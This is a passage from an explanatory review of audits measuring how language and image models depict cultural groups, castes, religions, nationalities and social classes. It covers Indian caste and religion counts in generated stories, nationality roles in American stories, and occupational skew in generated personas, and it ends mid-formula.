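# How Language Models and Image Generators Depict Cultural Groups and Social Classes

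## What representation means here, and how a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Generative AI models produce text or pictures in response to a short written request called a prompt. The prompt rarely describes everything the result will contain, and the details the model fills in are its defaults. Researchers studying how these systems depict cultures and social classes mostly examine defaults, using audits in which they send a system many planned prompts and measure patterns in the output.

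The prompt "a living room" leaves most of the picture's details open. The floor could be parquet, tile, carpet, concrete or packed earth. The seating could be a sofa, cushions or plastic chairs, and the paint on the walls could be one year old or twenty. There may be a shrine, a crucifix, a large television, or a bed in the corner because the family also sleeps there. Almost all of these details place the household somewhere in the world and at some level of income. "A story about a wedding" leaves other details open: the couple's names (which often suggest a religion, a nationality or a caste), who officiates, what the guests eat, who pays and whether paying is a strain.

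Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, discuss several such gaps. What counts as breakfast, or as a pet, varies with culture. A detailed picture of "a man counting money in a car" has to place him in some country, because national institutions determine what the banknotes and number plate look like and which side the steering wheel is on. Hutchinson and colleagues also point out that words and pictures leave out different things. A story can leave out the bride's income and every other sign of wealth, but a photographic picture of her house has to show the walls, so pictures nearly always contain some such sign.

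*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls unrequested details "attribute hallucination", giving the example of "a wedding cake" that always comes out tall, tiered and white. The term is harsh, since any picture of a cake has to include details the prompt didn't specify, but it is a problem when those details are the same every time. Researchers also differ in which unspecified details they consider. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) includes instructions for writing deliberately vague prompts, and its examples of things to leave open include gender, age, ethnicity, clothing colour, background and time of day, but not country or wealth.

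### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Suppose the text is "The bride wore a" and the model gives "white" 60 percent and "red" 25 percent (invented figures). Software that always picks the likeliest token will write "white" in every story, while software that picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, will write it in about 60 stories out of 100. Lowering a setting called temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and raising it spreads the choice more evenly. Each token also changes the probabilities of those that follow. Once a story has a priest chanting Vedic verses, a mosque is unlikely to appear two paragraphs later, so one early token can settle the religion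 of the whole story.

Most text-to-image systems go through these steps:

1. In some products a language model first rewrites the user's prompt. This is prompt revision, and it is optional.
2. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that stand for its meaning.
3. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise bit by bit, with the numbers from the encoder steering each step.
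4. A decoder expands the result, which is in a compressed form, into a full picture.

Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

Defaults can enter as explicit text when a prompt is revised, before the image is generated. *Lens* (2026) instructs its rewriter to produce one precise description of a single scene without asking the user questions, and permits "reasonable visual details" where these make the image concrete and coherent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that may question the user first, but is then instructed to fill in "the most likely choice" for anything visually important that remains open. The instruction does not specify whether that means likely in Lagos or in Ohio. Experiments have measured the effect of revision separately, but someone who sees only the finished picture cannot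 tell whether the rewriter or the image model added a detail such as a sofa.

### Frequency, role and range

Because outputs vary from run to run, it takes many pictures to see how a model depicts a group. Together they show how often the group appears, in what roles and with what traits, and how varied the depictions are. Under-representation means that a group appears less often than in a stated reference, such as a census. Stereotyping ties a group to a fixed set of traits, roles or objects. Flattening reduces a varied group to a narrow range of depictions, whether or not they are insulting.

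A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In an imaginary country, 30 percent of people are Hill people and the rest are Coast people. Three models each write 100 stories about a hospital, with one main character per story.

| Invented model | Hill characters in 100 stories | What they do | How much they vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Two doctors, a nurse, a patient | Different ages, homes and tastes |
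| B | 30 | 28 cleaners and patients, two doctors | Different ages, homes and tastes |
| C | 30 | Same mix of roles as the Coast characters | 29 come from a mountain village, wear an embroidered shawl and quote a grandmother |

An audit that only counted how many people from each group appear would find a problem with model A but not with the other two. Nothing in model C's stories is unkind, and someone who read only one of them would have no reason to complain.

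Some audits measure separately which groups appear and which roles they are given. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of story prompt. "Power-neutral" prompts, such as one about a doctor working an overtime shift, show which nationalities appear at all. "Power-laden" prompts, such as one about a doctor treating a patient in need, show which nationalities are cast as the doctor and which as the patient.

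Studies of images also need care in deciding whom to count. For *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) asked for illustrations of short scenes. ChatGPT-4o rewrote each scene before passing it to DALL-E 3, an image model that OpenAI has since replaced. Ferreira recorded the main figure separately from the people in the background. In all 20 pictures of scenes about a judge, the judge was a white man, but 12 of the pictures had women in the background. Counting everyone together would have made the courtroom look much more mixed. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, so the study is more useful for its method than for its numbers.

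For traits, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) uses the default rate, which is the share of images labelled as showing the stereotyped option when the prompt does not name the attribute. The researchers generate the images with Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, then labels each image as showing the stereotyped option, its opposite or neither. The rate depends on the labelling model's judgement, which is presumably why the researchers used two labelling models.

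Frequency is hard to judge because it needs a reference distribution, such as population shares, job statistics or a set of real photographs, and many prompts don't have one. As Ferreira points out, technology conferences in Silicon Valley and Nairobi have different crowds, and the prompt "a technology conference" doesn't say which place is meant. A reference distribution is easier to find when the prompt names a place. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write stories about births, weddings and deaths in four named Indian states so that they could compare the characters with each state's population.

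A gap between output and reference is not a harm by itself. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of invented workers in 41 occupations, found women over-represented in high-status professions where they are scarce in reality, which some readers would call aspirational. People still disagree about what outputs should match.

### Representational harm

The usual terms for the harms come from a 2017 keynote by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, at a machine learning conference. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocative harm happens when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software repeatedly rejects women's mortgage applications. Representational harm happens when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines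 of identity", whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job.

The difference affects what evidence researchers can collect. They can count the applicants who were refused mortgages, but a story in which the Hill character is once again the cleaner takes nothing from any particular person. Crawford argues that such a story can still do harm by shaping how society sees the group, and that one kind of harm can lead to the other. The example in the talk was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up ads for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see one of these ads and let it influence the hiring decision.

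Seth and colleagues give Crawford's categories of representational harm as four:

- Stereotyping assigns characteristics unfairly to all members of a group.
- Denigration uses culturally or historically demeaning terms. Bender gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that joined in hate speech.
- Non-recognition is a system's failure to acknowledge that a group exists. Software that takes a smiling East Asian face for a blinking one would fit here, and so would an image model that answers a request for a small community's wedding with its larger neighbour's.
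- Under-representation limits a group's visibility. Bender's example is an image search for "CEO" that returned more white men than actually hold the job.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified six sub-types of representational harm. Three of them, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups, largely overlap with Crawford's list. As an example of erasing, they quote a woman who was planning to marry her female partner and whose searches for lesbian weddings kept returning straight ones. The paper adds alienating people by ignoring that their group membership matters to what is shown, denying them the chance to say who they are, and "reifying" social categories, which means treating human differences as fixed and natural. It also names four other categories of harm, including allocative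 harm and quality-of-service harm, where a product works worse for some people.

Shelby and colleagues consider the harm of reifying groups especially likely when software or human raters assign people to groups by their looks. Many image audits classify the people in generated pictures this way, so they risk causing the harm themselves.

Under all these definitions, a depiction counts as harmful only if it reinforces a social hierarchy. An audit can document the depiction, but a claim of harm needs either further argument or evidence about the people who see the output.

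### Markedness

Linguists call a word form marked when something is added to it, as -s is added to form most English plurals. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) trace how scholars applied this idea to social groups, observing that writers in the United States typically leave a white person's race unmentioned but often mention the race of anyone else. The dominant group is treated as the norm, while other groups are labeled and described in more detail.

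The idea explains how the same group can be both missing and exaggerated. A prompt with no label ("a wedding") produces the unmarked group. When the prompt includes a label ("a Nigerian wedding"), the features that mark the group may crowd the picture. Ferreira treats these as two separate problems and uses the sociological term exnomination for the dominant group's status as an unspoken default. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts exnomination as a fifth category in Crawford's scheme.

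To measure markedness, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce 2,700 self-descriptions from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that were significantly more frequent in the descriptions of a marked group than in those of the unmarked one. In one GPT-4 example, a white man mentions pale skin that reddens in the sun. A Middle Eastern nonbinary person describes eyeliner that recalls Egyptian royalty and hair that moves like desert sand. A filter for insults would miss these descriptions because none of the language is hostile.

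Those models are old now, but *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeated the word analysis and still found that words such as "heritage" and "culture" set non-white personas apart. Fewer of the descriptions were stereotyped when the prompt signalled the group through a name instead of stating it, or when the prompt took the form of an interview.

The method requires the researcher to decide who counts as unmarked. Cheng and colleagues chose white people and men because those groups are the default in English-language web text, and they note that other settings have other defaults. Stories set in India would need a different baseline.

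### Stand-ins for culture and class

Every audit measures culture indirectly, through stand-ins. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined the word. The most common stand-ins were region (37 papers), language (35) and both together (17).

Country is a convenient proxy for culture because it fits into a prompt and comes with official statistics, but it hides differences within the country. Language groups many countries together, as with Spanish or Arabic, and the label usually means the standard variety rather than what people speak at home. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers and found similar problems throughout, as well as the concern that a fixed list of cultural facts becomes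 outdated as the culture changes.

Researchers know this, but their practice has not changed much. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, surveyed more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025, and found that datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) considers such measures useful as long as nobody treats them as complete.

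Class has had far less attention. In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found only about 20 that engaged with socioeconomic status. Social scientists measure socioeconomic status by income, education and occupation, or ask people to place themselves on a ladder. *The AI Gap* (2025) used a ten-step ladder with 1,000 people, counting steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

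Researchers auditing generated text can't ask a character to place themselves on a ladder of social status, so they have to rely on a stated income or job. Income doesn't capture savings, schooling or prestige. A doctoral student and a cleaner, for example, may earn the same. Occupation leaves out people without paid work, and feminist scholars have criticised how it handles women whom society expects to stay at home.

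In pictures, the proxy for social class is visible affluence, meaning the condition of the walls, the appliances and the car outside. It doesn't show debt or savings. It is also hard to separate from culture, because an earthen wall is a sign of poverty in one place and an ordinary building material in another. A rater who scores every earthen wall as poor will find some countries poor partly because of the scoring rule.

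Religion and caste, the proxies that Seth and colleagues used for India, have their own problems. The researchers inferred religion from the objects and rites in each story. For example, they classified a story as Hindu if it mentioned Vedic chants or *prasad*, the food that Hindu temples give out after prayers, and as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque. About 8 percent of stories had no clear religious markers. This method works for stories about ceremonies with many rituals, but it would do poorly on stories about everyday events such as a bus ride, where such markers are rarer.

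Caste is a hereditary ranking, traditionally tied to occupation, and it exists among non-Hindu Indians too. It overlaps with class, but a high-caste family can be poor. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, and the researchers sorted the ones that appeared into the four groups used in Indian law: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and the General category. These groups can be compared with population figures, but they are so broad that a model could give every Scheduled Caste character the same well-known caste and still match the group's official share of the population.

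## Counting the castes, religions and nationalities of characters in generated stories

Indian law sorts castes into broad groups so that governments can reserve public jobs, college places and legislative seats for the disadvantaged ones. The Scheduled Castes are mostly Dalits, people whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. The Scheduled Tribes are tribal communities outside the caste system. The Other Backward Classes, or OBCs, are castes from the middle of the hierarchy that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else is in the General category, which includes socially dominant castes such as Brahmins and Rajputs.

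Seth and colleagues used these four categories to count characters in stories about births, weddings and deaths. They generated 7,200 stories with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, and set them in Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west. Each prompt had three versions. In the baseline version, they requested only a 500-word story and didn't show the model its earlier ones. In the other two, they included the model's earlier stories and requested either "another story" or "a different story", without saying what should differ.

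Half of the stories were used to count religions and the other half to count castes. For the caste stories, the prompt also told the model to mention the caste of the main participants "if and where relevant". The caste figures therefore show which castes the model mentions when the prompt brings up caste, which isn't quite the same as what it does by default. The researchers read every story and looked up the caste names in central and state government lists.

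### Caste in Uttar Pradesh and Odisha

The gap between the stories and the population was widest in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Each story row in this table gives percentages for a set of 100 stories.

| Uttar Pradesh | General | OBC | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population figures in the study | 20 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Births, baseline | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
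| Births, "another" | 73 | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Births, "different" | 65 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| Deaths, baseline | 77 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Deaths, "another" | 23 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
| Deaths, "different" | 23 | 54 | 19 | 4 |
| Weddings, baseline | 84 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Weddings, "another" | 39 | 48 | 10 | 1 |
| Weddings, "different" | 42 | 41 | 16 | 0 |

General castes make up about a fifth of the state's population, but they account for three quarters of the births in the baseline stories and an even larger share of the weddings.

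The four figures in the population row add up to only 91. The paper also puts the three disadvantaged groups at 64 percent of all Indians, but its separate national figures for them add up to 69. It attributes the OBC shares to the 2011 census, which counted Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes but not OBCs. The reference list names the Socio Economic and Caste Census, a separate survey that began the same year, but the government left the caste counts out of the results it published in 2015. The OBC shares must be estimates from somewhere else, which makes the General shares estimates too, since the General category is whatever remains.

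The main finding still holds. The census did count Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which make up about 21 percent of Uttar Pradesh, leaving 79 percent for the General and OBC categories together. The baseline births would match the state only if OBCs were 3 percent of its people, and no estimate is close to that. The shortage of Scheduled Caste characters (4 percent of births, against 20 percent of the population) doesn't depend on the OBC figure. Smaller gaps are less certain. If the nine missing points all belong to the General category, its share of the population is 29 percent, and its excess in the "another" weddings shrinks from 19 points to 10.

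Requests for variety had no consistent effect. In Uttar Pradesh, they made a modest difference to the castes in birth stories but cut the General castes' share of death stories from 77 percent to 23 percent. In Rajasthan, asking for "a different story" about a birth produced a mix of castes almost identical to the population's. In Odisha, the same words raised the Scheduled Tribes' share of death stories from 16 percent to 70 percent, compared with 22 percent of the population, and reduced the General castes' share to 3 percent.

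The study's design may cause part of this instability. The baseline stories are independent of one another, but in the other two versions the model's context includes its earlier stories, so a tribal funeral in an early story can influence all the later ones. A hundred stories produced this way are closer to one long trial than to a hundred short ones, and a second run might give quite different results. The paper's significance tests, however, treat them as separate trials.

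The Odisha stories about death also show that a group can appear often without being depicted accurately. Many of them call their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe, and they tend to present death as a celebration close to nature, with music and dance. A tally by legal category counts a story about an unnamed tribe the same as one that accurately describes a particular tribe's funeral. Caste names that the researchers couldn't find in the official lists or online appeared at a rate of 18 percent in Odisha and about 2 percent in Uttar Pradesh, where one story concerns a "Dashkumar" caste that doesn't seem to exist.

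### Marriages between castes

Marriage across caste lines is still taboo in many Indian families, and Seth and colleagues expected GPT-4 Turbo to write about it rarely. They found the opposite. In Uttar Pradesh, about 9 percent of real marriages cross the lines between the General, OBC and Scheduled Caste categories. In the stories the figure was 18 percent at baseline, 68 percent for "another" and 65 percent for "different". (The chart's caption describes these numbers as differences from the real rate, in which case each is 9 points higher. The argument below is the same either way.)

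One possible explanation is that the model picks the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. If a group's share of the population is *p*, the bride comes from that group with probability *p* and the groom comes from some other group with probability 1 − *p*. Adding up *p*(1 − *p*) over all the groups gives the rate of mixed marriages that chance alone would produce. For Uttar Pradesh the calculation leaves out Scheduled Tribes and rescales the other shares, so that 20, 50 and 20 become 22.2, 55.6 and 22.2 percent:

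0.222 × 0.778 + 0.556 × 0.444 + 0.222 × 0.778 ≈ 0.59

The researchers consider their results largely consistent with this figure of 59 percent. That is fair for the two requests for variety, but the baseline rate of 18 percent is far below it. Rajasthan's baseline rate is also far below the prediction, at 16 percent compared with 63.

The fit improves if the formula uses the castes in the stories instead of those in the population. As the researchers acknowledge, the model is presumably drawing on its training data and not on Indian demographics. Baseline weddings in Uttar Pradesh are 84 percent General, 10 percent OBC and 4 percent Scheduled Caste, and putting those shares into the formula gives 25 percent. The same calculation for Rajasthan gives 19 percent. These rough figures suggest that the model was pairing brides and grooms more or less at random from a mostly General pool, without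 following the custom of marrying within one's caste.

Chance doesn't fully explain the rate of mixed couples. In the Uttar Pradesh wedding stories requested with "another", random pairing would make 58 percent of couples mixed, given the stories' own shares of each group. The observed rate was ten points higher. Words such as "barriers", "acceptance" and "inter-caste" were typical of the stories that followed a request for variety, so some of them were evidently about a couple defying convention, a stock plot that would raise the rate above chance. Every couple in the wedding stories was heterosexual.

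### Religion

The prompts for the other half of the stories didn't mention religion or caste. These baseline stories were at least 97 percent Hindu in eleven of the twelve combinations of state and ceremony. The exception was deaths in Odisha, at 83 percent.

Uttar Pradesh is 19 percent Muslim, yet all three sets of stories about weddings there depicted only Hindu ones. If religions appeared in proportion to the population, the chance of 100 baseline stories including no Muslim weddings would be 0.81^100, or less than one in a billion. The researchers excluded stories whose religion they couldn't determine, but the gap is too large for those exclusions to explain.

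Requests for variety changed the characters' religion much less than their caste. In Tamil Nadu, four of the six sets of stories were entirely Hindu and the other two were 99 percent Hindu. In Odisha the stories moved away from Hinduism, but towards tribal religion and hardly at all towards Islam. There, 97 percent of the "different" death stories fell into the category for other religions. Only the "another" death stories in Rajasthan had about the right share of Muslims, at 8 percent against 9 percent of the population. Seth and colleagues call the overall pattern "winner-takes-all" and point out that Hindu users, unlike users who want a Muslim wedding, don't need to specify the religion.

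### Foreign characters in American stories

Researchers have also counted nationalities in stories about everyday life rather than ceremonies. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories of about 100 words each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. They wrote 50 scenarios from school, work and personal life, each with a power-neutral and a power-laden prompt. They ran every prompt 1,000 times on every model, which produced 250,000 stories for each type of prompt.

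Shieh and colleagues studied race, gender and sexual orientation. They estimated race from first names because the stories seldom gave surnames, and their main source was a file of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. If, hypothetically, 70 percent of voters called Dana were white and 20 percent were Black, each Dana in a story would count as 0.7 of a white character and 0.2 of a Black one. This method works for averages over thousands of characters, but it cannot determine the race of a particular Dana. It also cannot determine nationality, since a character called Juan could be a Mexican or an American whose family has lived in Texas for two centuries.

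To count nationalities, Nguyen and colleagues searched the same stories for explicit mentions of countries. Simple word matching does this badly, since "Mexican" may describe food and "Jordan" may refer to Michael Jordan. When word matching assigned a nationality to the subordinate character, it was right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a language model the researchers trained for the task.

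The paper counted 9,050 power-laden stories with a character linked to a country other than the United States. Such characters had the dominant role in 145 stories and the subordinate role in 8,919, with 14 stories counted in both. The paper concludes that characters with immigrant identities are 61.5 times more likely to be the struggling student or the patient than the star student or the doctor.

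The prompts produce part of that ratio. All of them contain the word "American", and the power-laden ones attach it to the dominant character, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". Because only the patient's nationality is left open, the doctor can have a foreign connection only through something like an Italian grandmother. The power-neutral stories have just 210 foreign characters, but many of those prompts involve only one person, whom the prompt makes American. A fair measurement would need prompts that leave both nationalities open, such as "a doctor treats a patient", and the data contain none.

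The study's stronger evidence concerns which foreigners appear in which roles, because the wording can't explain that pattern. Italy accounts for 42 percent of the foreign nationalities in dominant roles, nearly always because a character is teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food. No African country appears in a dominant role. To compare countries, the researchers calculated how often each appeared in each of 150 possible roles, then grouped countries with similar profiles. They measured variety with entropy, which is low when a few roles account for most appearances. The last column below converts entropy into the number of equally common roles that would give the same value.

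| Countries | Most common role | Share of appearances | Equivalent number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee with an American software developer as mentor | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
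| Fourteen countries, including France, Italy, Japan, Brazil and Cuba | Friend who learns a skill from an American | 19.5% | 19 |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

Pooling fourteen countries adds some variety by itself, but the gap between 7 roles and 19 is large. The nurse's patients come from four countries where the United States has had a major military presence in the past 75 years, although the grouping used only the roles. Some of the results are absurd. In one story from Claude 2.0, Juan, who has just moved from Mexico, struggles in Spanish class until an American called Sara offers to help him.

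### Recomputing the shares

Two of the percentages in Nguyen and colleagues use the wrong denominator. One is the share of power-neutral stories that portray immigrants, which the paper reports as 1.8 percent, compared with 14.3 percent of the US population. The 1.8 percent is 210 stories divided by the 11,830 power-neutral stories that mention a foreign country in any way, including as a cuisine or a holiday destination. As a share of all 250,000 power-neutral stories, 210 is 0.08 percent.

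That makes the under-representation look twenty times worse, but the census isn't a very good reference because it counts everyone born abroad, while the audit counts only characters whose foreign origin is mentioned in a 100-word story about an "American". The audit doesn't count a nurse called Ahmed with no stated background, or one who "came from Cairo", because it looks only for countries and nationalities.

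The researchers ran a second study to test whether the models simply favour whatever country the prompt names. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and gave the dominant role to a character from each of 195 countries in turn ("a star student from Iran who mentors a struggling student"). They generated 1,500 stories per country, 292,500 in all. Only 172 contained a foreign character, always in the subordinate role.

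This is a steep fall from 8,919, and the change of model might be the cause. The paper rejects that explanation because the rates for American prompts look similar, at 1.8 percent in the first study (8,919 of 500,000 stories) and 1.4 percent in the second (21 of 1,500). But the second study used only power-laden prompts. The first had 250,000 stories of that kind, so the comparable rate is 3.6 percent, which would have produced about 54 subordinate foreigners in 1,500 American stories instead of 21. The newer model, or the change from "American" to "from the United States", did make a difference.

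A comparison within the second study avoids the problem because it uses the same model and prompts and changes only the country. The American prompts produced a subordinate foreigner in about one in 71 stories. The other 194 countries produced 151 in 291,000 stories, or about one in 1,900. The next highest was the Netherlands, with 6 in 1,500. Real migration can't account for this, because foreigners are a far larger share of the population in Qatar or the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. The model does seem particularly prone to writing stories in which an American helps a foreigner, as Nguyen and colleagues concluded, although their argument for it doesn't work.

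The second study also found that phrases such as "bustling market" and "mango tree" were more common in stories whose main characters came from the Global Majority (here the 135 countries of the UN Group of 77), while "final exam" and "coffee breaks" were more common in the rest. Mangoes grow in many Global Majority countries and few others, so "mango tree" alone is weak evidence of stereotyping. The difference in "final exam" is harder to explain this way, because exams take place everywhere.

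### Newer models and other languages

All of these stories are in English, and most come from models that companies have since replaced. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion, a region of origin or a type of job, and placed the character in one of 36 situations. Three language models read each of the about 650,000 stories and recorded 19 attributes of the character. Caste isn't one of those attributes, so the study can't be used to update the Indian figures.

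The language of the prompt strongly affected where characters came from. Among characters with an identifiable origin, 84 percent were South Asian in Hindi stories and 78 percent were European in Ukrainian ones. Portuguese stories were 80 percent Latin American and less than 3 percent European, so few of their characters came from Portugal. French stories were more mixed, with 31 percent of characters from Europe, 24 percent from North Africa and 10 percent from sub-Saharan Africa. Many of the smallest shares, at around 1.5 percent, are close to what the prompts alone would produce, because each region is named in 36 of the 2,844 prompts per language, or 1.3 percent. In English stories, for example, characters from Oceania seem to appear almost only when the prompt names that region.

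English stories had slightly more Latin Americans (37 percent) than North Americans (33 percent). Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models to include more Latinos. Another possible explanation is markedness. The figures leave out every character whose origin the readers couldn't identify, and an English story about someone called Sarah is unlikely to mention that she is American. If stories are more likely to mention a character's background when it is Latin American than when it is North American, Latin Americans will make up a larger share of the identifiable characters than of all characters. Knowing how many characters were left out would help to settle whether this happened.

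The study's main purpose was to find associations between attributes. It measured these by lift, which is how often something appears alongside a given attribute divided by how often it appears overall. In 12 of the 23 models, characters whose prompt gave them a job in business, finance or law were Jewish unusually often, with a lift of 8.8. If one character in a hundred is Jewish overall, that means about nine in a hundred characters with these jobs are Jewish, so a high lift can still reflect a small number of stories. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and, in the main analysis, had a lift of at least 2.

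Several of the results concern the same groups as the older audits. In the tables that Le Jeune and colleagues published with the paper, Muslim characters were more often immigrants in all ten languages, and characters in science and technology jobs were more often South Asian in nine, so the stereotype of the Indian programmer in the 2023 stories evidently persists. Kenyans and Nigerians in the 2023 stories were mostly patients, but in six of the models in the newer study, characters with healthcare jobs came from sub-Saharan Africa more than three times as often as characters in general. That may be real progress, but the newer study records only the main character, so it would miss any African patients in the background.

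A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom, 90 percent of them white, judged which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. They found some in every model, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and slightly more in more capable models. When a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two of the ten languages about half the time. British raters may well miss a stereotype that an Indian reader of Hindi would recognise, so the counts for some languages are probably too low.

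### One plot for 236 countries

A set of stories can feature every nationality equally often and still be monotonous. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory.

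A reading of the stories showed that most had the same plot. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city. The community is losing touch with its traditions, or a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. The main character organises a festival or some other event, people rediscover their heritage, and the place recovers. In an American story this may involve reopening a disused train station. In a Ghanaian one, the young people are absorbed in their phones until someone teaches them the traditional dances. Norwegian heroines wander into the forest and meet spirits, who warn them about the developers. Some Indian characters want to leave the village for an education, but many of them also return. The stories contain almost no romance or serious conflict.

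The stories differ between countries mostly in their scenery. Norwegian stories have fjords and mountains, and Palestinian stories nearly always have an olive tree. Word counts pick up these differences easily. They also picked up a difference in how the stories use "stand", which in Palestinian stories means standing together or standing firm and in Norwegian ones mostly means physically standing. But the same counts would make the 236 sets of stories look more varied than they are, because stories with different scenery use different words even when they share a plot.

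Rettberg and Wigers read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled many other countries and asked colleagues to read stories from places they knew, but they did not count plots. They found that the same material kept coming back after about ten stories per country. This is good evidence that the plot is very common, but it doesn't give a percentage or show how much more varied human writers would be with the same instruction. Readers could tally plots by recording a few events for each story, such as whether the main character comes home and whether there is a festival.

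The prompt may also cause some of the nostalgia. A model asked for "a Norwegian story" can reasonably write about being Norwegian, and so about heritage. If asked for a story about a dentist in Bergen, it might not include forest spirits. The dataset includes 50 stories whose prompts named no nationality. If those are also about small-town festivals, then naming a nationality doesn't explain the festivals.

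## Social class in generated personas, occupations and stories

Class is harder to count in text than nationality or religion because a story needn't mention money, and caste is only a rough guide to class. To find out which classes a language model writes about, researchers mostly look at the characters' jobs or ask the model to state each character's class.

### Jobs in generated text and in the world

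Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families invent a social role for each participant in simulated chatrooms. Llama 3.1 8B generated 5,300 roles and the others 1,100 each. Another language model sorted the roles into the nine main groups of ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, and human annotators checked the classifications.

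The largest gap was in low-paid manual work. Farming, forestry, fishing and "elementary" jobs, such as cleaning and portering, employed 40.2 percent of the world's workers in 2023 but made up only 0.7 percent (DeepSeek Chat) to 6.4 percent (InstructGPT) of the invented roles. Professionals, such as doctors, teachers and engineers, are 10.4 percent of workers but made up 26.6 percent (DeepSeek Reasoner) to 62.2 percent (Llama 4) of the roles. Professionals and managers together are 14 percent of workers but made up about three quarters of Llama 4's characters.

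World employment is a demanding benchmark for English text. Rich countries have more professionals, and only a few percent of their workers farm, so the gaps would be smaller in a comparison with the United States. But rich countries also have many cleaners, warehouse workers and kitchen staff, who are nearly absent from the output too. The task may also have affected the results, since a request for someone to chat with could favour articulate professions.

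Bian and colleagues attribute the gap to reporting bias: people write about some jobs far more than others, and models learn from that writing. They used Google Books as a stand-in for training data and counted how often it mentions job titles from each group. Professionals account for 52.2 percent of the mentions, managers for 13.6 percent, and the farm and elementary jobs for 1.7 percent. The mix of roles the models generate is much closer to these figures than to the real workforce.

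This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The counts depend on the list of job titles, and a novelist can write about someone picking beans without using the words "farm labourer". Companies also later train models by rewarding the answers people prefer, which could favour prestigious jobs too. Bian and colleagues examined emotional tone and repetitiveness in two datasets of such preferences, but not occupations.

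### Class in 120,000 personas

A persona is a short profile of an invented person, which a designer might use to think about customers. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 models, nine from OpenAI (ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5) and three from the French company Mistral. They prompted the models to "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and to include each person's name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

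The audit shows how models assign class when they have to vary it. Strictly speaking, it doesn't measure a default, because the prompt asks for diversity and for a class in every profile. The models chose their own class labels, from 11 different ones in Mistral Medium to 100 in GPT-5 mini. The researchers had GPT-5, one of the audited models, group these into lower, middle and upper class, and then checked the result themselves.

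They measured how strongly class goes together with other attributes, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

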